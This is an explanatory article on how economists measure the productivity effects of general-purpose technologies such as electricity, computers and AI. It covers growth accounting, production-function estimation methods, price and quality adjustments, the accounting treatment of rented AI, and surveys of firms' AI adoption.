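# Measuring the productivity effects of general-purpose technologies in firm data and in AI developers' internal reports

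## What productivity is and why a general-purpose technology is hard to see in it

Productivity is how much output a worker, firm or economy produces from a given amount of input. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is used in many industries, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in those industries. Economists expect such a technology to raise productivity almost everywhere eventually. But more than once, one has spread for years while measured productivity barely changed, and debates over why have produced a number of methods for studying a technology's effects inside firms. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest case, and it is unusual because the companies that develop it also use it and now report that it is speeding up their own research.

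The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), a working paper published in a journal in 1995. It lists three characteristics. First, the technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input. Second, it can keep improving technically, so that its cost keeps falling or its quality keeps rising. Third, it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes it more worthwhile for users to invent things of their own, and their inventions make it more worthwhile to improve the technology.

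Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80 per cent by 1930. Cheaper power was only part of the gain. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so owners had to crowd the machines around the engine according to how much power each needed. Small electric motors let them put each machine where it best suited the flow of work, and they redesigned whole factories to do so. Computing followed a similar course. The price of a kilobit of memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to under a cent about two decades later, while banks wrote their own software for processing transactions and changed their procedures to suit the software.

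Those inventions by users make the technology's effect on productivity hard to measure. A factory owner who buys motors but keeps the old floor plan gets cheaper power and little else. The larger gain needs a second round of invention, by different people with their own budgets. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that this innovation will come "too little, too late" if makers and users deal with each other only at arm's length. Two firms that buy the same machine on the same day may therefore get quite different results from it.

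### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labour productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. It rises when technology improves, when workers become more skilled, or when the firm gives each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to all measured inputs combined, so adding equipment does not by itself raise it.

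The economist Robert Solow worked out the usual way of calculating TFP, known as growth accounting. It starts from a production function, the relation between a firm's inputs and the output it gets from them:

Q = A × f(K, L)

Here Q is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, which multiplies whatever the inputs produce. Over a year, the growth of A is approximately

ΔA/A ≈ ΔQ/Q − α × ΔK/K − (1 − α) × ΔL/L

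where Δ means "change in" and α is capital's share of the value of output. In words, TFP growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share.

Suppose output grows by 4 per cent, capital by 5 per cent and hours by 1 per cent, and that capital's share is 30 per cent. Capital then accounts for 1.5 points of the growth (0.3 × 5) and labour for 0.7 (0.7 × 1), which leaves 1.8 points of TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 3 per cent, of which 1.8 points come from TFP growth and 1.2 from the 4 per cent growth in capital per hour (0.3 × 4). The official American figures also adjust for changes in workers' skills and experience, and the industry-level figures subtract the contributions of energy, materials and purchased services as well. A firm's monthly fee for rented AI counts as a purchased service.

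If a firm buys computers that add exactly as much to output as they cost, its labour productivity rises but its TFP doesn't change. A study that finds the technology raised labour productivity can therefore be consistent with one that finds no effect on TFP, even for the same firm in the same year.

TFP is also a residual, or what is left over, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance". It includes the effects of better management and economies of scale, as well as errors in the data. Using an input's share as its weight makes sense only if markets are perfectly competitive, so that each input earns the value of what its last unit adds, and if doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. Under those assumptions, a surge in customer demand should not change the residual. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* tested this prediction and found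 that it fails in many industries, apparently mainly because of increasing returns and market power. A surge in a firm's sales can therefore look like technical progress even when its technology has not changed.

### What exactly the evaluator is asking

"Do computers raise productivity?" is too vague a question to answer. An evaluator has to specify whose productivity, which use of the technology, which output to measure, over what period, and compared with what alternative. Research on computers in the 1980s shows that findings depend heavily on these choices. Brynjolfsson (1993) reviewed that research in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, and several of its apparent contradictions seem to arise because researchers were answering different questions.

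Output per worker can mislead when it is calculated for only one group of workers. The economist Stephen Roach reported that output per production worker rose by 16.9 per cent between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6 per cent, and he concluded that the problem lay in the office. In a hypothetical example from Brynjolfsson, a firm's new scheduling program lets it replace two truck drivers with one clerk. The firm becomes more productive, but its output per office worker falls because it now has more office workers for each delivery. Measured gains also depend on how the technology is used. One study found gains from computers that processed transactions but none from those that supported sales strategy or carried internal messages.

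The choice of output measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a technology helped. Gary Loveman studied 60 business units over five years and estimated that computers had contributed roughly nothing to their output. Barua, Kriebel and Mukhopadhyay used the same data but measured intermediate outcomes, such as inventory turnover, product quality and new product launches. Computers were associated with better results on three of their five measures, though the improvements were mostly too small to show in market share or return on assets. Reporting only intermediate outcomes will therefore give a much more favorable picture than reporting only final ones.

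In earlier work, Brynjolfsson found that spending on computers had its strongest effects on how firms organised themselves two to three years later, so a one-year study would have missed them. The measured gain also depends on what the spending is compared with. Morrison and Berndt estimated that the last dollar manufacturers spent on computers brought in about 80 cents of value, which is a gain of 80 cents compared with not having the computer but a loss of 20 cents compared with keeping the dollar.

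### Solow's remark and the explanations that compete

The best-known statement of the puzzle is Solow's (1987) remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." It comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, his review of a book on American manufacturing. The book announced a revolution in programmable automation but did not show a break in productivity growth, arguing that this would depend on how well firms used the machines. Solow called this a cop-out. He observed that everyone felt they were living through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan.

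US labour productivity growth slowed from 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2 per cent between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) puts growth at 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 per cent from 2005 to 2016. Robert Gordon, a prominent pessimist about growth, accepts that computers drove the faster growth of the first period but regards it as a one-off.

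National figures were unlikely to show whether computers raised productivity. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) examines several responses to Solow, one of which is that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense, because they made up a small share of output and of the capital stock. Brynjolfsson calculated that in the early 1990s the stock of information technology was worth about 10 per cent of national output. If it earned a return of 20 per cent, it added 2 per cent to output, and since the stock had taken about 30 years to build up, it added less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year to growth. Any return between −20 and +40 per cent would have changed annual growth by no more than about a tenth of a point. The national figures were therefore compatible with computers being either a very good or a very bad investment. Firm data offer a better chance of measuring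 the effect, because firms adopt a technology at different times and in different amounts.

Four explanations remain in play when a technology is all around and productivity has not moved.

The simplest explanation is that the technology has no effect worth mentioning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this "false hopes" and give the example of nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why firms keep buying the technology. One possible reason is that managers have as much trouble measuring the benefits as researchers do, and so spend out of habit or in their own interest. However, an average effect of zero is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because the technology may help some firms and hurt others. A study of 138 medical-supply wholesalers found no significant average effect of computers, but it also found that heavy users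 tended to perform either very well or very badly.

The technology may also raise productivity without the gain appearing in the data. Official statistics measure gains in variety and convenience poorly, firms write off training and software in the year they buy them, and a survey may list a firm as a user when hardly anyone there uses the technology. The usual objection is that statisticians have always missed some of the benefits of new goods, so mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has got worse. Likewise, in firm data, errors that affect users and non-users alike will not hide a difference between them. In 1993 Brynjolfsson thought measurement problems might account for most of the computer productivity puzzle. In 2019 he and his co-authors cited four studies of the later slowdown, which used different methods and data and all found that mismeasurement was not the main cause.

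They instead favoured delay as the explanation. It takes time to build up enough of a technology to affect productivity, and longer for its users to discover and pay for the changes that make it useful. David (1989) drew this lesson from older technologies such as electricity. Measured productivity may even fall first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The idea is plausible but a little too convenient, since its supporters can say in any year that the gains are still to come. It becomes testable once someone predicts when the gains will arrive, or identifies spending on reorganisation that should precede them.

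The remaining possibility is that the gains are real for the firms that get them but come at other firms' expense. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and automated trading of financial instruments, and in both, a good part of one firm's gain is another firm's loss. Unlike the other explanations, this one cannot explain a missing gain at the level of the firm, as Brynjolfsson points out, because firms that spend heavily should be pulling ahead of those that do not.

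| Explanation | What adopting firms' records show now | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | No gain | Still no gain with better records and after a long wait |
| Mismeasurement | Little or no gain | A gain appears in the same years once someone records output, inputs or use properly |
| Delay | Little or no gain, perhaps a dip | The gain grows with years since adoption, and comes first where firms have reorganised work |
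| Redistribution | A gain | Rivals lose about as much, and the industry total stays flat |

More than one row of the table can apply at once, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow that each of the explanations may play some part. The table also assumes that adopters differ from other firms only in the technology, which is seldom true. If well-run firms adopt first, their records will show an advantage even where the technology has no effect.

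### The AI developer as a firm that makes research

An AI developer's research staff use working hours and computing power to produce better models and cheaper ways of training them. The developer can therefore be described as a firm with a production function whose output is research. Labour productivity is then research results per researcher. TFP is research results relative to the combined input of researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running any AI that does research.

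Suppose a developer gets twice the results from the same research staff in a year when it also quadruples its computing power. Labour productivity in research has doubled, but whether TFP has risen depends on how much the extra computing power would have contributed without AI, which output per researcher does not measure.

An AI developer's research isn't sold as such, so it has no price and no agreed unit. National accountants have the same difficulty with government and non-profit bodies, whose output they estimate mainly from staff pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes those bodies from its main productivity measures because output estimated this way moves with inputs and tends to imply little or no productivity growth. If a developer valued its research at cost, its measured productivity also could hardly rise, however good the AI was. Revenue is no substitute, because it depends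 on demand, pricing and research done years ago. The remaining options are proxies such as merged code or completed experiments, which measure early steps towards the final output, much as inventory turnover did in the computer studies.

An AI developer that uses its model well may have a better model the following year, because its researchers use what they produce as a tool for the next round of research. A manufacturer does not get a better electric motor just by using its motors well. When this happens at an AI developer, comparing its productivity from one year to the next partly means comparing two different technologies, and simple growth accounting has no term for this feedback.

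A research result is also worth most to the developer that finds it first. If two developers race to the same result, each may be working faster than before, but the field gains only one result. When a rival adopts a published method that was developed with AI, it benefits from AI it never used. This narrows the measured gap between users and non-users and makes the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

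The small number of AI developers also makes productivity effects hard to measure. Economists who study computers can compare many firms, some of which adopted them late or never. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and it would be hard to find one whose researchers don't use it. Useful comparisons therefore have to be made within each company, between teams, tasks or dates, and they depend on records the company holds.

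## Calculating productivity from a firm's accounts

A firm's accounts list its sales, wages, purchases and equipment, but economists have to calculate its productivity. Two economists who start from the same accounts can get quite different answers, because they may count output differently, use different price indices, weight the inputs differently or make different assumptions about how productivity changes from one year to the next. The choice of assumption matters a great deal in studies of a new technology, because one common assumption rules out the effect the study is meant to measure.

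### From sales to a residual

Output can mean either sales or value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials, energy and services that the firm bought from others. Suppose a factory sells goods for 100 and spends 50 on materials, then finds a way to make 2 per cent more from the same workers, machines and materials. Its sales rise from 100 to 102 and its value added from 50 to 52. The same improvement therefore correctly counts as a 2 per cent gain in a study that uses sales and a 4 per cent gain in one that uses value added.

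The next step is to remove inflation by dividing the money figures by a price index, or deflator. Few datasets contain the prices that each firm charges, so economists usually use an industry-wide index.

Labour is the easiest input to measure, because firms know how many people they employ and often how many hours they work. Capital is harder. Accounts show what the firm paid for its equipment at various dates, and the economist has to turn those payments into a stock. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2013), in *R&D and Productivity*, use a standard rule:

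K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + I(t−1)

Here K(t) is the capital stock in year t, δ is the share of it that wears out each year, and I is investment. Equipment that a firm buys in one year becomes productive in the next. The depreciation rate δ is usually an assumption, and mistakes in it build up over time. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2016), in *Production Function Estimation and Capital Measurement Error*, suggest using the previous year's investment to correct for such mistakes, since most datasets include it.

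Now take a consulting firm that buys almost nothing from other firms, so that its sales and its value added are nearly the same. Its sales rise by 8 per cent in a year when prices in its industry rise by 2 per cent, so its deflated output rises by about 6 per cent. Labour rises by 1 per cent and capital by 4 per cent. With weights of 0.65 for labour and 0.35 for capital, TFP growth is

6 − (0.65 × 1) − (0.35 × 4) = 6 − 0.65 − 1.40 = 3.95 per cent

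With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 it would be 4.25 per cent.

### Where the weights come from

Each input's weight should be its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of that input and the same amount of everything else. The simplest approach is to use cost shares, so if labour accounts for 65 per cent of the firm's costs, its weight is 0.65. The reasoning is that a firm trying to keep its costs down will adjust its inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of output. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015) point out in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* that this makes cost shares equal to elasticities in the Cobb–Douglas production function, the standard form in which each elasticity is constant.

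Cost shares need no regression, so they work even for a single firm, but they give the right weights only if the firm can adjust its inputs freely. If a company builds a factory and the expected demand doesn't arrive, capital makes up a large share of its costs but adds little to output. Hiring and firing costs cause the same problem for labour. This is a particular worry with a general-purpose technology, because a firm halfway through reorganising its work around one probably doesn't have the mix of staff and equipment it wants.

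The alternative is to estimate the weights by regression, from data on many firms:

y = β₀ + βₖk + βₗl + ω + ε

Here y, k and l are the logarithms of output, capital and labour, and βₖ and βₗ are the weights. Productivity has two parts. The manager knows the first, ω, when choosing inputs, but the economist doesn't. Ackerberg and colleagues' examples of ω include managerial ability, the quality of a farm's soil and the rainfall a farmer expects. The second, ε, covers surprises that come after the manager has chosen inputs, and errors in recorded output.

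An ordinary regression estimates labour's contribution to output by comparing firms that have many workers with firms that have few. But a firm that expects to be productive hires more people, so large workforces tend to go with high ω, and the regression overstates labour's contribution. Marschak and Andrews described this problem in 1944.

When a regression includes several inputs, the upward bias tends to be largest for those that a firm can adjust most quickly. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers found this pattern in Colombian and Chilean plants in *On the Identification of Gross Output Production Functions* (2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2020). Ordinary regression gave materials too much weight, and labour and capital too little. It also tended to understate how much productivity differed between plants.

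Economists first tried to solve the problem by comparing each firm only with itself in other years. This works if ω never changes within a firm, but a general-purpose technology is supposed to change it. The method also tends to produce implausibly low weights for capital. Another approach uses differences in wages and other input prices between firms, because a firm facing high wages hires fewer people however productive it is. But a firm may pay higher wages because its staff are better, and Ackerberg and colleagues think that trustworthy price differences for every input are fairly rare.

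### Using a firm's decisions to reveal its productivity

In *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, Olley and Pakes (1996) used the fact that managers act on what they know about their firm's productivity. If two manufacturers have the same capital, the one investing more is probably more productive. An economist can therefore infer productivity, ω, from investment and capital together, and control for it without observing it directly. Economists call this a control-function method.

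Olley and Pakes got markedly different and more plausible weights than older methods gave. They found that productivity in the industry grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to more productive plants. Their method also accounts for unproductive plants being more likely to close, which leaves an unrepresentative group of survivors in the data.

Many plants invest nothing in a given year, and the original method discards those observations. Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) therefore used purchases of materials or energy in place of investment, since a working plant buys these every year.

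Ackerberg and colleagues then found a flaw in both methods. Each estimates labour's weight in a first step, while holding constant the capital stock and the purchases that reveal ω. But if a manager chooses labour and materials at the same time, based on the same capital and ω, then labour can be worked out from capital and materials. That leaves no independent variation in labour from which to estimate its weight. Software will still produce an estimate, but it will usually be unreliable. One exception is when workers call in sick after the firm has ordered its materials, because labour then varies for a reason unrelated to ω.

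Their own procedure postpones the estimation of both weights to a later stage. In its simpler form it goes as follows:

1. Regress output on a flexible function of capital, labour and materials. The predicted values are output without the surprises and recording errors in ε.
2. Choose trial weights for capital and labour, and subtract the weighted inputs from predicted output. What remains is a trial value of ω for each firm in each year.
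3. Predict each firm's ω from its own value a year earlier: ω(t) = g(ω(t−1)) + ξ(t). The function g can take almost any shape. The remainder, ξ, is news about productivity that the manager could not have foreseen the year before.
4. Check whether ξ is uncorrelated with decisions that the manager made before the news arrived, namely this year's capital, which the firm ordered last year, and last year's labour. If it isn't, go back to step 2 with new weights.

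The search can go wrong because it has a false solution as well as the true one, as Kim, Luo and Su (2019) confirmed in simulations in *A Robust Approach to Estimating Production Functions*. In large samples, the false solution lies at extreme weights, so it may not be a concern.

A more serious limitation is that ω must be the only hidden influence on how much material a firm buys, given its capital and labour. If a firm has negotiated a secret discount from its supplier and buys more as a result, its productivity will be overestimated. Ackerberg and colleagues' version allows for lasting hidden differences in the prices firms pay for capital and labour, but not for materials. Levinsohn and Petrin's allows for such differences only in the price of capital, and Olley and Pakes's doesn't allow for any. Dynamic panel methods, an older family, allow for all three but require productivity to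 follow a simple linear pattern over time. Ackerberg and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to try both approaches, since agreement between methods with different assumptions is more convincing than either result alone. Schrimpf (2022), in *Estimating Production Functions*, a set of lecture slides, complains that researchers have repeatedly used control functions "without fully thinking through the underlying model and assumptions".

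Gandhi and colleagues raised a different objection, which applies to studies that measure output by sales. Ackerberg and colleagues designed their procedure for value added, where materials help to reveal ω but need no weight. One way to justify this is to assume that the firm uses materials in fixed proportion to output, as a bakery uses flour. When a study uses sales instead, materials do need a weight, and the procedure cannot estimate it. Once the economist has accounted for capital, labour and last year's inputs, materials vary only because of ξ, this year's news, but the method needs variation that is unrelated to ξ. Gandhi and colleagues proved that infinitely many production functions then fit the data equally well.

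Changes in the price of materials over time could solve this in principle, but in their simulations the estimates remained clearly biased even with 50 years of data and twice the price variation observed in Chile. The estimates began to approach the true values only in large samples with ten times the observed variation.

Their solution partly returns to cost shares. A firm that can adjust its materials freely will buy them until the last unit just pays for itself, so the economist can infer their weight from the share of revenue the firm spends on them. The economist can then estimate the weights of labour and capital from earlier decisions, as before. In its basic form, the method requires firms to take market prices as given, a strong assumption for any firm with a distinctive product.

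The choice between sales and value added therefore matters for studies of AI. A firm's payments for rented AI are purchases from another firm, but firms buy AI partly to do work that employees would otherwise do. There is little reason to expect AI use to stay in fixed proportion to output, as a bakery's use of flour does. The usual justification for value added, which relies on that fixed proportion, looks weakest for the firms that use AI most.

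### Putting adoption inside the calculation

Many studies of a technology first estimate TFP for every firm and then regress it on whether the firm adopted the technology. But step 3 of the procedure above predicts a firm's productivity only from its own past productivity. If adoption also affects productivity, the TFP estimates used in the regression are based on the false assumption that it doesn't.

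This inconsistency biases the result. When adoption raises productivity, step 3 leaves the gain in ξ. Firms often buy equipment around the time they adopt, so ξ is then correlated with capital. Step 4 forces that correlation to zero, and it does so by giving capital too much weight. The economist then subtracts too much for the adopters' new equipment, and their TFP gain looks too small. The amount lost is roughly

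(excess weight on capital) × (adopters' extra growth in capital)

If capital's weight is 0.10 too high and adopters' capital grew by 30 percentage points more than other firms', the calculation understates adopters' productivity growth relative to other firms' by 3 percentage points before the second regression.

De Loecker (2010), in *A Note on Detecting Learning by Exporting*, a working paper that led to a journal article in 2013, showed this for exporting. Many studies had found that exporters were more productive but that starting to export did not make firms more productive. De Loecker replaced the equation in step 3 with

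ω(t+1) = g(ω(t), e(t)) + ξ(t+1)

where e(t) records whether the firm exported in year t. He applied it to 7,915 Slovenian manufacturers between 1994 and 2000. Capital's estimated weight fell by 30 per cent on average. New exporters had also expanded their capital much faster than other firms, so the correction made a real difference: after four years it added between about 1 and 7 per cent to the estimated productivity gain, depending on the industry.

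If exporting has no effect on productivity, estimates from the new equation should show none. The correction does not always lead to large estimated effects. In later work on French manufacturers, Barrows extended Gandhi and colleagues' method to exporters and estimated gains of 0 to 4 per cent a year.

De Loecker notes that the argument applies equally to technology adoption, research spending and mergers. For AI, e(t) would record whether a firm has adopted it and, ideally, how much the firm uses it. Adoption should also enter step 1, because adopters may buy different amounts of materials and services than equally productive non-adopters. Adding adoption to the production function as another input is not enough, because that would force the estimated gain to be the same percentage for every adopter and imply that a firm could swap workers for "being an adopter" at a fixed rate.

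Doraszelski and Jaumandreu made a similar change for research and development (R&D), letting a firm's productivity depend on its R&D spending the year before. In data on more than 1,800 Spanish manufacturers in the 1990s, the effect of R&D depended heavily on how productive the firm already was, so a single average would have hidden much of the difference between firms. They also found that, depending on the industry, between 25 and 75 per cent of the variation in productivity came from events firms could not predict when they set their R&D budgets. If AI adoption is similarly unpredictable, two firms that adopt it in the same way may get very different results, and a study of a few adopters will reveal little about the typical gain.

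Including adoption in the equation does not show how productive adopters would have been without the technology. If a new chief executive brought in AI and better management in the same year, the estimate would combine the effects of both.

### Revenue productivity and quantity productivity

The consulting firm's 3.95 per cent gain relied on an industry deflator. Suppose the firm in fact raised its own prices by 5 per cent, which is 3 per cent more than the industry index. Its quantity of output then rose by about 3 per cent, not 6, and its TFP growth was

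3 − 0.65 − 1.40 = 0.95 per cent

Revenue productivity, which includes the firm's own prices, grew by 3.95 per cent, while quantity productivity, which excludes them, grew by only 0.95 per cent. About three-quarters of the apparent gain therefore came from charging more. A firm that used AI only to work out which customers would pay a higher price could show a similar gain in revenue productivity without producing more.

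Deflating revenue by an industry price index can also understate a firm's productivity growth. If the consulting firm had let its prices fall 3 per cent behind the index, its quantity productivity would have grown by 6.95 per cent, and the industry deflator would have hidden almost half of that. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where the data record each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers with high quantity productivity tended to charge lower prices, presumably because they could afford to, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Foster and colleagues argue that earlier research on firm survival had understated the importance of efficiency for this reason.

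Adjusting a productivity figure for prices does not always make it accurate, because the weights given to inputs may also be wrong. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) argues that when revenue is used in place of quantity, the data determine neither the production function nor productivity under general conditions. Deflated sales can safely replace quantity only if all firms charge the same price for equivalent goods.

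Data on prices help separate changes in efficiency from changes in price. In the Spanish survey that Doraszelski and Jaumandreu used, each firm reports how its prices have changed. *Exporting and Plant Level Efficiency Gains* (2024) uses records of the revenue and physical units of each product at each plant. Dividing revenue by units gives the price, and dividing the price by an estimate of the plant's markup gives its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If a plant passes a cost saving on to its customers in full, its revenue productivity may not change, but its marginal cost will fall.

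### Changes in quality

The figure of 0.95 per cent is right only if the consulting firm's clients got nothing for the extra 3 per cent they paid. If they paid more because its reports had improved, the firm produced more, and 3.95 per cent is more accurate. Ackerberg and colleagues accept that money values may be better than physical counts when quality differs a lot, provided that all firms face the same menu of prices for each level of quality.

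Neither figure includes an improvement that the firm doesn't charge for. Suppose the consultants use AI to check every source in a report but charge the same fee. Sales, prices and the number of reports don't change, so measured productivity doesn't either. This could easily happen when competitors get the same tool at the same time and none can raise its fees. An evaluator would need direct evidence of quality, such as error rates or how often clients send work back.

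### AI rented by subscription

When a firm buys a server, it records the server as capital and spreads the cost over several years. If it rents AI by subscription, it normally books the fee as a running cost, and its capital stock doesn't change. Suppose a firm replaces $50,000 of labour a year with $50,000 of AI and produces the same output. The table compares renting the AI with owning equipment that costs the same each year.

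| Thousands of dollars a year | Before | AI rented | AI owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI subscription | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Value added | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Labour | 650 | 600 | 600 |
| Capital, at annual cost | 350 | 350 | 400 |
| Value added per dollar of labour | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.67 |

In either case, the firm spends the same total to make the same output, so it is no more efficient and a correct calculation gives no TFP growth. But value added per dollar of labour rises by about 3 per cent if the firm rents the AI and by about 8 per cent if it owns it. An economist who used sales as output and counted only labour and capital as inputs would make a worse mistake if the firm rents the AI, because the 7.7 per cent fall in labour, with a weight of 0.65, would appear as a 5 per cent rise in TFP.

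Subscriptions also need their own deflator. If the fee stays the same while the AI gets 20 per cent better, the firm is using 20 per cent more AI in real terms. With AI at 5 per cent of costs, that accounts for about 1 per cent more output (0.05 × 20). If the price index misses the improvement, measured AI input won't change, and the extra output will be counted as the firm's own TFP growth even though it came from the AI supplier.

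Accounts often combine AI fees with other software and services, so these corrections cannot be made from the published figures. An evaluator needs the fees listed separately and some record of which AI systems they paid for. Even then, the accounts will mostly treat the time staff spend redesigning their work around AI as an ordinary wage cost, although it may be an investment in later output.

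## Recording which firms use the technology, and allowing for errors

To estimate how a technology affects productivity, economists need to know which firms use it and when they started. Company accounts rarely show this, so researchers rely on surveys, job advertisements, patents, annual reports, payment records and software logs. Estimates of use differ widely between these sources. At the end of 2025, one US survey found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, while another implied that 78 per cent of workers had an employer that used it. Errors in these records also distort the estimated effect on productivity, usually making it look smaller.

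### Inventing, building and buying

Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reviews the data available on firms and AI and argues that different datasets can lead to different conclusions because they measure different things. She distinguishes inventing AI from using it, building the capability in-house from paying another company for it, and what firms do from what investors think they do.

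A study that identifies AI users by their patents would count a bank that runs its call centre on rented AI as a non-user, because the bank has invented nothing to patent. Counts of AI inventions based on patents also depend on how AI is defined. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci 2026), a review of 44 studies, cites research in which four methods of identifying AI patents produced estimates of 3 to 17 per cent for AI's share of all US patents.

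Only six of the 44 studies compared firms that build AI with firms that buy it. Another 11 could observe only one kind of firm, because patents and trademarks identify only developers and a vendor's sales records identify only its customers. In French data that Castellacci cites, firms that developed their own AI still had a productivity advantage after the researchers allowed for selection, but firms that bought it did not. The average effect in a dataset may therefore depend on how many firms of each kind it contains.

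Firms that buy the same technology also differ in how they use it. The consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own notes on past software migrations. Coding errors reportedly fell by half. A competitor could buy the same assistant and use it without adding its own data, and almost any dataset would show the same technology use for both firms.

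### What each kind of record captures

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Firms’ Technology Use with Employees’ Job Data*, proposed identifying a firm's technology use from its staff instead of its patents. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), they measured AI investment from the AI skills that employees list on their CVs. This works best for firms that build AI, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without employing a machine-learning engineer.

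Job advertisements can also reveal some buyers, if they mention AI tools as part of the work. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) searches nearly all online US job postings for mentions of generative AI, and finds that the industries that mention it most are also those whose executives most discuss using it in earnings calls. This suggests that postings are a reasonable guide to which industries use AI, but a study of firms needs to identify the right firms within each industry. Postings will miss firms that aren't hiring or whose staff already have the skills.

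Annual reports cover large listed companies well. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) extracts every paragraph containing an AI-related keyword and scores the company from 1 (no mention of current use) to 5 (AI is at the core of its strategy and financial performance). The score depends on what the company chose to disclose.

Payment records show that a firm bought an AI product, but not whether anyone used it. They also miss free tools and AI bundled with other software. More than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses data from Ramp, a financial-technology company. The Census Bureau's figure for about the same time was less than half as high. Ramp's customers may not be typical businesses.

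Usage logs give the most detail, but usually for one product. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations. (OpenAI employed or paid all of the authors.) Among organisations that had adopted by June 2025, the amount of text the product generated grew about fourfold by March 2026. A yes-or-no record of adoption would show no change. But the logs leave out personal accounts and other companies' products, so the 11,784 listed companies that the study treats as non-adopters may include many AI users. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that this could make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

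| Record | What it captures best | Users it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Official survey of firms | Use that the respondent knows about and thinks the question covers | Firms whose staff use AI informally |
| Patents | Invention | Almost all buyers |
| CVs and job postings | Hiring for AI skills | Firms that buy AI or aren't hiring |
| Annual reports and earnings calls | What managers tell investors | Unlisted firms, and firms that keep quiet |
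| Payment records | Purchases | Users of free or bundled tools |
| Usage logs | How much staff use one product | Users of other products |

### How a survey's wording changes the answer

For some time, surveys of American workers found that 35 to 40 per cent used AI at work, while the main survey of firms found that 5 to 7 per cent of businesses did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this gap to the wording of the firm survey.

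The Census Bureau runs that survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, every two weeks. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used AI only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead.

| Period | Question asks about | Businesses using AI |
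|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| 3–16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17–20% |
| 21 September to 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

The first two figures come from the think tank EIG, the range for the following winter and spring from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the November and autumn 2026 readings from a chart of Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are much more likely than average to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the Bureau's October 2026 release and finds that, averaged over six surveys, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

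The rise from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent is growth, because the question's wording stayed the same. Most of the earlier jump from 10 to 17.3 per cent came from a change in the wording, and its size varied between industries. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the new question raised reported use by 159 per cent in manufacturing and by 47 per cent in professional services. A study that used the old question would therefore have understated AI use much more in manufacturing than in professional services.

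Question wording doesn't fully explain the differences between survey results. The main European survey asks about eight specific AI technologies used for any purpose, and about five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. Applying that ratio to the American production figure from early 2025, the St. Louis Fed economists predicted that 34 per cent of American firms would report using AI when asked the broader question. The actual figure was 17 per cent. They suggest that a list of specific technologies may remind respondents of uses that a single general question does not.

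Weighting also matters, because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, which counts each firm in proportion to its workforce, gives a figure of 78 per cent. Weighting the Census answers in the same way closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap, although Allen thinks that differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason for it. The rest presumably comes from the wording of the questions, who answers them, and perhaps pressure on executives to appear up to date.

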